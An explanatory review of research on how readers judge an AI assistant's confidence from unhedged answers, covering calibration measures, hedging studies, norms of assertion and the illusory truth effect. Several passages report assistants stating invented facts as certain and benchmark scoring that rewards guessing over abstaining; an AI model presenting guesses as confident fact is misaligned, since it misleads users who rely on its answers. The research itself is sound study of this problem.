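# How users infer an AI system's confidence from its default answers

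## Model confidence, readers' estimates and how the gap is measured

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, seldom gives a figure for how likely its answer is to be right. When nobody has asked the system to state its certainty, readers therefore judge the reliability of its answer, called a default answer, from the wording, length, detail and layout. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied how people make this judgement and how far it misleads them. Their work depends on distinguishing several things that people call "confidence" in everyday speech.

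In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" and reported the results in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). DeepSeek's reply began with "Of course!" and gave the wrong expansion, "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT and Claude gave two other wrong expansions, although ChatGPT's reply first noted that the letters can mean different things. No reply included "I don't know" or a request for context.

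### Five quantities

Accuracy for a single answer, such as DeepSeek's reply, is whether it is right or wrong, and for a set of answers it is the share that are right. Model confidence is a probability that the answer is right, taken from the model's own output. Nobody reported it for DeepSeek's reply, and it may have been low. Implied confidence is how sure the assistant seems from content and style alone, and "Of course!" makes it high. The reader's estimate is the probability that a reader gives to the answer being right. Reliance is what the reader then does with the answer, such as pasting the expansion into a report.

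How confident an AI sounds, how likely a reader thinks its answer is to be right, and how much the reader relies on it can easily differ. A reader who has watched chatbots invent acronyms may notice the sure tone and still give the answer a 20% chance of being right. Another reader, facing a four-option question on an unfamiliar subject, may give the AI's choice a 40% chance and each of the others 20%. That reader does best to pick the AI's choice on every such question, relying on it completely despite giving it less than an even chance of being right.

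Most studies measure how likely readers think an answer is to be correct, how much they rely on it, or both. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants how probable it was that an AI's answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, participants then answered for themselves, and in 82% of responses they chose the AI's answer. The researchers call the probability estimates "human confidence" and use them to infer how sure people think the model is. This is often reasonable, but a reader who notices the AI's confident tone and discounts it may think the AI is sure without thinking it is likely to be correct.

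Researchers can also ask people directly how confident an AI seems. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 replies each and had them use a slider to complete the sentence "I think the AI is ____ % confident about its answer". Participants rated accuracy separately on a five-point scale. To estimate confidence from the text instead, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's confidence scores for hedges, words such as "probably" and "might" that mark uncertainty, and built a tool that turns hedges into numbers.

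### Reading a model's confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure its confidence on a multiple-choice question directly. They prompt the model with the question and its options, then look up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose these are .20, .10, .40 and .10, with the remaining .20 spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, .80, gives .25, .125, .50 and .125, so the model's confidence in its choice, C, is .50.

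Steyvers and colleagues used this procedure with two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. They then prompted the model again to explain the answer it had favoured, and showed participants only that explanation. In their illustrative example, the model assigns its chosen option a probability of .46, a reader of the explanation estimates .95, and the option is wrong.

Free-text answers need another method because the same answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording is not the probability that its content is right. In one method, called pTrue, the model first answers the question. A second prompt then gives it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true", rescaled against "false" in the same way, is used as its confidence.

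The third method, which needs no access to probabilities, is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. For the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of these replies could take it for a fact, but the disagreement among them suggests guessing. Their 2026 paper turns the idea into a rule in which the model generates two answers, judges whether they are consistent, and abstains if they are not. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, the rule lowered the share of right answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 from 49% to 42%, and the published scores imply that its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to about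 14%. A refinement of the method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning before counting.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures their stability, but a model can be consistently wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In all ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1.

A percentage that the model gives on request is a different quantity from the three above, and usually a worse guide. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that token probabilities correspond to accuracy better than the ratings models write on request, which tend to be too high. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same shortfall. *Metacognition and Uncertainty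 Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews research on metacognition, the capacity to monitor one's own knowledge, and concludes that people and models can look alike in it while many differences remain. Token probabilities track correctness fairly well on the kinds of question researchers have tried, but that isn't enough evidence to call them "what the model knows".

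Ordinary users don't see numerical measures of a model's confidence, and researchers often can't either. Tao and colleagues note that providers frequently withhold token probabilities and that repeated sampling is expensive. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) queried five models through a cloud service that returned empty probability fields on every call, so they had to work from the text of the answers.

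### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination matter whether the probabilities come from a model or from its readers. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match the actual frequency of outcomes. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the extent to which right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

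The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by their score, takes the distance between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M the number of bins, |Bₘ| the number of answers in bin m, conf(Bₘ) their average score and acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right. A value of zero means that the average score equals the share of right answers in every bin.

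Discrimination has the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{right}}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{wrong}}} I(C_i>C_j)$$

C is a score, i indexes the right answers and j the wrong ones, and I is 1 when the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. A value of .5 means the scores separate right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one.

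Ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, show how the two measures behave.

| Answer | Outcome | Model confidence | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | .95 | .89 |
| 2 | right | .90 | .95 |
| 3 | right | .85 | .76 |
| 4 | right | .75 | .91 |
| 5 | wrong | .70 | .78 |
| 6 | right | .65 | .74 |
| 7 | wrong | .55 | .93 |
| 8 | right | .45 | .85 |
| 9 | wrong | .35 | .72 |
| 10 | wrong | .25 | .87 |

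The first calculation uses model confidence, grouped into bins of width .2. Answers 1 to 3 fall in the top bin, where the average score is .90 and accuracy is 1, so the distance between them is .10. Answers 4 to 6 average .70 and two of the three are right, so the distance is .033. Answers 7 and 8 average .50 and one is right, so the distance is zero. Answers 9 and 10 average .30 and neither is right, so the distance is .30. Weighting each distance by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of .3 × .10 + .3 × .033 + .2 × 0 + .2 × .30 = .10.

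The reader's estimates fall into only two bins. For six answers, the estimates are above .8 and average .90, but four of the six answers are right (.667), a gap of .233. For the other four, the estimates average .75 and two answers are right (.50), a gap of .25. The ECE is .6 × .233 + .4 × .25 = .24.

The AUC is based on 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model confidence is higher for the right answer in 21 of them, an AUC of .875. The three exceptions are wrong answer 5, which ranks above answers 6 and 8, and wrong answer 7, which ranks above answer 8. The reader's estimates put 14 pairs in the right order, an AUC of .58. The calibration gap (the reader's ECE minus the model's) is .14, and the discrimination gap (the model's AUC minus the reader's) is .29. Both terms come from experiments at the University of California, Irvine, in which readers of default explanations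 had an AUC of about .59 or .60 and the models .75 to .78.

A general warning about AI errors can reduce the ECE, but improving the AUC requires something that differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose someone tells this reader that the assistant is right only 60% of the time, and the reader lowers every estimate by .24. The ECE drops from .24 to about .01. The AUC stays the same because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the estimates, and the reader is no better at spotting which answers are wrong.

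ECE ignores the direction of errors, so a given value may reflect too much trust, too little, or a mixture. It also depends on how the answers are binned. With a single bin for all ten answers, the model's ECE would shrink from .10 to .04, because underconfidence on the easy answers would cancel overconfidence on the hard ones. In the Irvine experiments, Steyvers and colleagues computed AUC for each participant, but they computed ECE for the whole group because each participant judged only 40 answers. Group ECE can hide individuals who err in opposite directions.

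### Why default answers are seldom hedged

Readers could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily if the wrong ones sounded less certain. Sadi and colleagues tested whether they do, using 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with its key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters coded the wording of the replies. The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only .56. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. The coding may also have affected the figures, since the raters agreed poorly at first and had to redo it.

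Part of the explanation is pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Spelling and grammar recur everywhere, so the model learns them almost perfectly. An arbitrary fact that appears only once, such as a person's birthday, has no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, and it will state the wrong ones as fluently as the right ones.

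Later training could teach a model to abstain or hedge, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Under plain accuracy scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost L points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is one half for a penalty of 1 and three quarters for a penalty of 3. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in their preprint give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

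This incentive explains guessing better than it explains tone, because a grader that checks only for the correct answer is unlikely to reward or penalize a "probably" in front of it. Training on human preferences is a more plausible cause of the tone. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names both pressures, the grading and the annotators' preference for fluent, confident answers.

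In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models favour confident answers by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models also favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. The evidence on length is mixed, however, since several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised long answers. Neither paper tests whether these preferences carry over to a finished commercial assistant, so the link from reward model to default answer is inferred from how the training generally works.

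Readers' ratings fit this account. Participants in a study by Nahar and colleagues recognised invented answers as less accurate than true ones, but still found them more satisfying than a refusal. A bare "I am unable to answer that question" averaged about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised that to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no reliable difference when they were frequent. A refusal is blunter than a hedge, but a developer who tuned an assistant on ratings like these would teach it to answer rather than refuse.

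## What an unhedged statement implies about the speaker

Most default answers are plain statements that don't indicate how sure the system is. Philosophers of language were studying what listeners conclude from such statements long before chatbots existed. The most influential account is Paul Grice's, which treats conversation as a joint activity in which each party says what the shared purpose calls for. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into maxims. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) condenses them to being informative (quantity), speaking knowledgeably (quality), being relevant and being clear. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Knowledge Norms*, under the maxim of quality, speakers should try to say what is true and should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack "adequate evidence"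 for.

### From plain words to good grounds

Suppose a woman at an airport asks a stranger which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he answers, "The flight to Paris leaves at gate 24." She can reason as follows.

1. He understands that she wants to catch the flight, and he is trying to help.
2. A helpful speaker follows the maxim of quality, so he says only what he has adequate evidence for.
3. A helpful speaker also follows the maxim of quantity. If he had doubts he would mention them, because she would then check the monitor herself.
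4. Mentioning them would cost him a word or two, such as "probably" or "I think".
5. He added no such word.
6. So he has adequate evidence that the flight leaves from gate 24.

Nobody goes through these steps consciously, but they show what the conclusion depends on. If the stranger is joking or never admits to doubt, step 1 or step 3 fails, and she can infer much less from his plain words. The same reasoning makes an exact figure sound better founded than a round one.

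Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) point out in *Assertion is Weak* that the hedged sentence "I think John will bring Indian" suggests the speaker doesn't know, because the speaker could have said "I know" and didn't. The plain sentence "John will bring Indian" doesn't suggest this, but it doesn't convey certainty either. Someone who overhears it can report that the speaker thinks John will bring Indian food, but not that the speaker is sure of it.

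### Rival norms of assertion

Grice left open how much evidence is "adequate". Later philosophers have tried to settle this by looking for the norm of assertion, the rule for when a person may state something without hedging. The four main candidates support different conclusions about the speaker.

| Norm | A speaker may say "p" only if | What a listener may infer if the speaker complied |
|---|---|---|
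| Knowledge | the speaker knows p | p is true, and the speaker's grounds are good enough for knowledge |
| Truth | p is true | p is true, though the speaker may have guessed |
| Justified belief | the speaker believes p for good reasons | the speaker has good reasons, but p may be false |
| Weak assertion | the speaker thinks p | p is the speaker's best answer, possibly with a probability below one half |

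Timothy Williamson's defence of the knowledge norm rests largely on how people talk. "How do you know?" is a normal reply to a statement, even when the speaker never mentioned knowing anything. A person asked whether it is raining can decline to answer by saying "I don't know", although the question was about the weather, not their knowledge. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. Defenders of weaker norms reply that a person who says something on excellent evidence and turns out to be wrong has done nothing improper. Sanford Goldberg takes a middle position, in which the grounds a speaker needs depend on what both parties can reasonably expect of each other in the conversation.

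Mandelkern and Dorst think the standard for making an unhedged statement is often very low. In one of their examples, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. A colleague who is asked who will win can say "It'll be Claire", although her chance is only 25%. In another, a game-show contestant admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began, but the host insists on a guess and the contestant says, "The war started in 1760." This answer is acceptable in the studio, where everybody knows it is a guess.

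Most benchmarks reward guessing, so a chatbot's position is close to that of a game show contestant whose host has encouraged guessing. The user has not been told this, so an unhedged answer looks to them like a stranger's reply to a question at an airport, which suggests that the speaker knows the answer.

### What ordinary speakers accept

Experimenters have tested these norms by describing a speaker's evidence and asking people whether the speaker should make the statement. John Turri, in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (2015), gave 193 people in the United States one of four short stories. In one, a customer asks Mallory, who runs a coffee shop, whether the coffee is from Colombia. Among participants who read that Mallory knows it is, 94% agreed that she should say it is from Colombia, compared with 4% of those who read that she doesn't know whether it is.

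People who read that Mallory doesn't know something may assume that she has no opinion or evidence about it. Turri therefore ran two more experiments, one in which she always believed the claim and one in which she always had evidence for it. Participants rated on a six-point scale whether she should say it. In the first experiment, agreement averaged 5.5 when she knew the claim was true and 2.5 when she merely believed it. In the second, it averaged 5.7 when she knew and 3.2 when she only had evidence. Turri concluded that people should assert only what they know. But his stories didn't say how strong the evidence was, and participants who imagined weak evidence would have objected even if they thought justified belief was enough.

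The two norms lead to different judgments when a speaker has excellent reasons for saying something false. In *The norm of assertion* (2018), Markus Kneer used a story in which June reads the time off a station clock and tells a friend on the phone. In one version, the clock stopped weeks ago and shows the wrong time. At most 3% of participants thought June's statement would be true, and between a fifth and a quarter thought she knew the time. Yet 85% said it was appropriate or permissible for her to give the time on the clock, and 65% said she should. A second story, about a man whose friend has secretly swapped her American car for a German one, gave similar results.

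Kneer's last experiment used the airport exchange, in which Carlos tells an elderly woman that the Paris flight leaves at gate 24. In one version, he has read this on the departure board. In the other, he couldn't find the flight there and believes it on a hunch. Among the 149 participants, 93% of those who read the first version accepted his statement, compared with 16% of those who read the second. Doubts about his sincerity don't explain the difference, since 85% of those who read about the hunch agreed that he believed what he said.

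Turri replied in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* that Kneer had used different kinds of answer options for his two questions. Participants chose between "yes" and "no" on whether Bob, in the car story, should say his friend drives an American car. On whether Bob knew this, they chose between "really knows" and "merely believes", which makes people less likely to say he knows. Turri gave 201 people the car story with matched options for the two questions. When Bob's belief was false and the options were plain, 93% said he should make the statement and 60% said he knew it. With options such as "actually should" and "only thinks he should", the figures fell to 22% and 2%.

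The wording of the question matters a great deal. It is less clear that this supports the knowledge norm, because the 60% of people who said Bob knows something false can hardly be right. Turri's explanation is that plain options let some participants answer from Bob's point of view. Turri and Kneer agree that no single norm holds without exception.

Three years after his first study, Kneer repeated the car and airport stories in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (2021), with 1,091 people reading in their native languages. When Bob's well-founded belief was false, 80% of Americans, 75% of Germans and 83% of Japanese still said he should state it. Kneer used yes/no options here, so Turri's point about wording applies, and these figures might be much lower with contrasting options. The airport results are harder to explain by wording. Carlos's statement was acceptable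 to 96%, 99% and 96%, in the same order, when he had read the board, and to 12%, 7% and 2% when he had a hunch.

People in three countries think a speaker should have much more than a hunch before making a plain factual statement, at least when a stranger needs the information. This is compatible with Mandelkern and Dorst's view that the standard varies with the setting. However, the participants judged what a speaker ought to say, not how likely the statement was to be true, and every speaker was human.

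### Whether the inference carries over to machines

A listener may assume that a speaker wants to help, but a chatbot may not want anything, so philosophers have asked whether chatbots can make assertions at all. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take the idea seriously. First, developers tune chatbots to be accurate, and people keep using them because they often are, so informing people is arguably part of their function. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating facts and telling stories, and the complaint that a model "hallucinates" makes sense only for output presented as fact. Third, when a user challenges a claim, a chatbot will typically defend it, explain it or withdraw it, much as a person would.

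The main objection to treating a chatbot's statements as assertions is that assertion requires a certain kind of mind. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept depends on deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. On this view, chatbots cannot assert if they have no beliefs and make no decisions. Grice's account of meaning is more demanding, because it requires the speaker to intend the listener to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention.

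Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn object for a different reason. They hold that something can make assertions only if others can sanction it for false statements, which requires that losing credibility be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of its complaints button. It responds to criticism, but nothing is at stake for it, and they think the same is true of current chatbots.

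Some philosophers take an intermediate position. Philip Nickel compares a talking machine to a child whose father sends her to buy flour. The child speaks, but the request is the father's. Williams and Bayne reply that it is usually unclear who plays the father's role for a chatbot. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-assertors", comparing them to children who are still learning to make assertions.

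A defender of chatbot assertion can also concede that chatbots don't make assertions and say that they make "quasi-assertions" instead. On this reply, which Almotahari sets out, chatbots lack beliefs and intentions, but readers learn from their sentences in the same way as from a person's. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller give the example of an airport loudspeaker. Passengers learn the gate from the announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it, so the employee's mental life seems to make no difference.

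Almotahari rejects the reply. In his view, people learn from one another's assertions through cooperation, which requires the speaker to respect the listener's goals in the conversation. Anyone who has that respect for us deserves it in return. We owe no such respect to present-day chatbots, so they cannot have it for us, and whatever we learn from them we learn in some other way. He suggests that a chatbot may be more like a clock, which gives people information without vouching for it. The argument depends on the claim that cooperation requires respect, and a defender of quasi-assertion could say that reliably helpful behaviour is enough.

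Readers have a practical reason to care about the comparison. A person who trusts a clock relies on its record and not on its good faith, and a stopped clock shows 5:30 as clearly as a working one. If chatbots are like clocks, the absence of a hedge is informative only to the extent that hedges turn up more often on wrong answers. Bayes' rule shows how much it should move a reader:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{no hedge})=\frac{P(\text{right})\,P(\text{no hedge}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{right})\,P(\text{no hedge}\mid\text{right})+P(\text{wrong})\,P(\text{no hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

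Take a reader who starts at 50%. Imagine a careful human expert who hedges 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An unhedged answer from this expert should raise the reader's estimate to .9/(.9 + .1), or 90%. At the hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues measured, 88.9% of a model's right answers and 75.3% of its wrong ones carry no hedge, so an unhedged answer should raise the estimate only to .889/(.889 + .753), about 54%. A reader who treats the chatbot like the expert makes a large error, whatever the truth about machine assertion. (Whether a system that invites this error is dishonest is a separate, ethical matter.)

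### Tests with plain machine answers

In late 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested whether people treat an AI system's plain answers as confident ones (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). They showed 25 Americans 106 difficult trivia questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin but not the answer itself. Participants chose between using Marvin's answer and looking it up later, so they had little but the wording to go on. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, as in "I'm sure it's", 86% of the time when it was plain, as in "The answer is", and 10% of the time when it expressed doubt.

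A plain statement thus had nearly the same effect as a claim of certainty. "Undoubtedly it's", at 84%, did no better than the plain form. Mild hedges fell in between, with "I believe it's" at 64%. The older models in the study included a marker of certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers unless the researchers asked for one.

The study's design probably exaggerates the effect. Each participant saw dozens of hedged openings alongside the plain ones, which made the missing hedge conspicuous. Someone whose assistant almost never hedges lacks that contrast and has less reason to read anything into a plain answer. Participants also had to choose one of two actions, so 86% reliance doesn't mean they thought the answer had an 86% chance of being correct.

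In further experiments with 25 new participants each, Zhou and colleagues showed Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and told people after each round how their choice had turned out. Relying on a right answer earned a point, and relying on a wrong one lost a point. When Marvin expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, people learned to follow the wording almost perfectly. In another version, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. In the later rounds, when its wording was accurate again, participants chose well only 86% of the time. In a version where Marvin instead needlessly hedged five right answers, participants recovered to 98%. So readers revise their view of the speaker, but a few confident errors can make even accurate wording less useful to them for some time.

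*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) used a similar task with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who answered 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language. Participants relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, although they relied on plain answers somewhat less in French and German than in English. Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. That fits Grice's reasoning, because hedging is routine in Japanese and a hedge that everyone uses is weak evidence of doubt. It may also explain how Kneer could find the same standard for speakers in Japan and the United States even though readers in Japan treat the wording differently.

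### Unqualified generalisations

Plain statements can also leave out how widely a finding applies. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" leaves unclear whether this holds for all patients, most of them or those in one trial. Linguists call such sentences generics, and earlier research found that language models often use them in place of more careful wording when summarising science. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense ("reduced") or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

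Across all groups, raters took generics to apply more widely than past-tense versions, by 0.36 points, and than hedged ones, by 0.30. They rated past-tense sentences 0.05 points more credible than generics, and hedged sentences 0.14 points less credible. This shows that a reader can take a plain sentence to claim more without believing it more, although the differences are small and the sentences came from journals, with no suggestion that an AI had written them.

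Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople and found them less credible. The two models read generics more broadly than laypeople and found them more credible. ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were about one point higher than laypeople's. When asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant result of medium size, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic, which many participants called overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, and its stated reason was that this wording was direct and easy for non-experts to use.

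## Why fluent and repeated text seems true

Readers respond to how easily they can take in a statement, as well as to what it implies about the speaker. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency, and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speech easy to understand, though neither affects whether a statement is true.

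People seem to learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that reversed the effect by leading participants to associate ease with falsehood. The habit is often sensible. In the paper's published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer points out that claims are easier to process when they are coherent, fit what the reader knows or have wide support, all of which are reasonable grounds for belief. But people can't tell where the ease comes from, so a readable typeface may make a claim seem true.

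### When polish is costly and when it is cheap

Easy-to-read prose can also be evidence about its writer. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the theory of costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence helped to develop. Suppose that polished prose brings a writer a benefit B, and that producing it takes effort c₁ for a well-informed writer and c₂ for a poorly informed one. If c₁ < B < c₂, the effort is worthwhile only for the well-informed writer, so readers are right to take polish as a sign of competence. Generative AI pushes both c₁ and c₂ towards zero. Everyone then produces polished prose, and readers can no longer use it to tell who is well informed.

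Even before AI, polished prose was an imperfect sign that a writer was well informed. If, for example, 80% of well-informed writers and 20% of poorly informed ones wrote polished prose, a reader who thought a writer equally likely to be either should have put the chance that the writer was well informed at .8/(.8 + .2), or 80%, after seeing polish. If AI raises both shares to 95%, the reader should stay at 50%. Someone who still applies the old rule will be 30 percentage points too confident.

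Fluency is a less reliable guide to truth with a chatbot, because the same model writes both the right answers and the wrong ones, usually equally well. When a claim is easy to read because it fits what the reader already knows, that ease may still be informative, since it depends on the claim as well as the prose.

### The repetition experiments

Most laboratory evidence on ease and belief comes from experiments that repeat statements. In the standard experiment, participants read or hear statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The repeated statements get higher ratings than the new ones, and this difference is called the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported it in 1977, using plausible statements such as the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial.

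Hassan and Barber tested how repeating a statement many times affects how true it seems. They showed 51 people in the United States 50 little-known facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, between one and nine times each, and asked how interesting each fact was. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these 50 facts and 50 new ones on a six-point scale. The repeated facts averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76. In a second experiment with up to 27 repetitions, truth ratings kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The results fit a logarithmic curve, on which the first exposure adds as much as the next two combined, or the four after those.

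Repetition can also make people doubt a claim. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times within one newspaper interview. More repetition increased readers' belief in the claim, but it also made them suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief.

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published between 1977 and 2025. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled estimate was 0.57, as they report in the *Supplementary Information* to their paper. But small studies had larger effects than big ones, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. The team corrected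 for this by fitting a line through the results:

$$g_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mathrm{SE}_i^2+\text{error}$$

Here gᵢ is one effect size and SEᵢ is its standard error, which shrinks as studies grow. The intercept β₀ is the expected effect in a study so large that its standard error is zero. Its estimate was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. This small effect comes from a single earlier exposure, because the team left out studies that showed a statement several times before the test.

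The effect varied considerably with the conditions of the first encounter and the kind of statement.

| Condition | Corrected effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Participants judged the statement's truth when they first saw it | 0.10 |
| Participants did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| Participants only read or listened | 0.47 |
| Nothing indicated whether the statement was true | 0.43 |
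| A cue indicated that it was false | −0.18 |
| A cue indicated that it was true | 0.70 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| Same wording the second time | 0.36 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.63 |

These figures don't adjust for other differences between the studies, and some are based on little data. For example, only 16 of the 366 effect sizes involved a change of wording, and the difference from exact repetition wasn't statistically significant. The evidence is much firmer that people are less susceptible if they consider whether a statement is true when they first see it. A reader who checks a chatbot's answer while reading it should therefore be better protected than one who skims it and remembers it a week later.

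General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. This suggests that standing notices that chatbots can make mistakes may not help much either, although the analysis included no notices of that kind. Phrases such as "it is unlikely that" did better, reducing the effect to about zero (0.01), but there were few such studies, and Hassan and Barber cite one in which repetition raised belief even when a qualifier cast doubt on the statement. "It is unlikely that" also marks a claim as likely false, whereas an ordinary hedge such as "probably" still endorses the claim with some reservation.

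The meta-analysis has weaknesses. The team judged that 139 of the 182 studies raised some concern about bias, mostly because the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance. Nearly all the research took place in Europe and North America. The analysis also can't settle why repetition makes statements seem true. The leading explanation is that repetition makes them easier to process. In a rival account, referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and the resulting coherence makes it seem true. Both accounts predict that a paraphrase should also make a statement seem truer.

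Believing repeated claims a little more can be rational. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which this habit makes beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes errs. The model predicts a weaker effect where most statements are false, and an experiment with 4,947 people confirmed this. With a chatbot, the habit should therefore do little harm on subjects where the model is usually right and a lot of harm on the obscure facts that it tends to guess.

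### Whether knowledge protects readers

In experiments by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

The disagreement since then concerns the order in which people use knowledge and ease. In a knowledge-first model, readers search their memory and fall back on ease only if they find nothing. In a fluency-first model, a statement that feels easy can be accepted before the search begins. Let k be the chance that a reader recalls the relevant fact, and f the chance that ease leads the reader to accept a statement. A reader who has neither to go on guesses, with a 50% chance of saying "true". For a false statement, the probability of accepting it is

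$$P_{\text{knowledge first}}=(1-k)\left[f+\frac{1-f}{2}\right]\qquad P_{\text{fluency first}}=f+(1-f)\,\frac{1-k}{2}$$

Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of recalling that the cheetah is faster. The first time the leopard claim appears, f is 0, and both models give a 10% chance of accepting it. If repetition raises f to .3, the chance rises to 13% in the knowledge-first model and to 37% in the fluency-first model, where knowledge protects the reader much less.

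Fazio's data favoured the fluency-first model. A later team reanalysed existing data and found that the two models did about equally well. They then ran two new experiments, with 324 participants in all, under conditions chosen to tell the models apart, and the results supported the knowledge-first model. It is still unclear which model is right.

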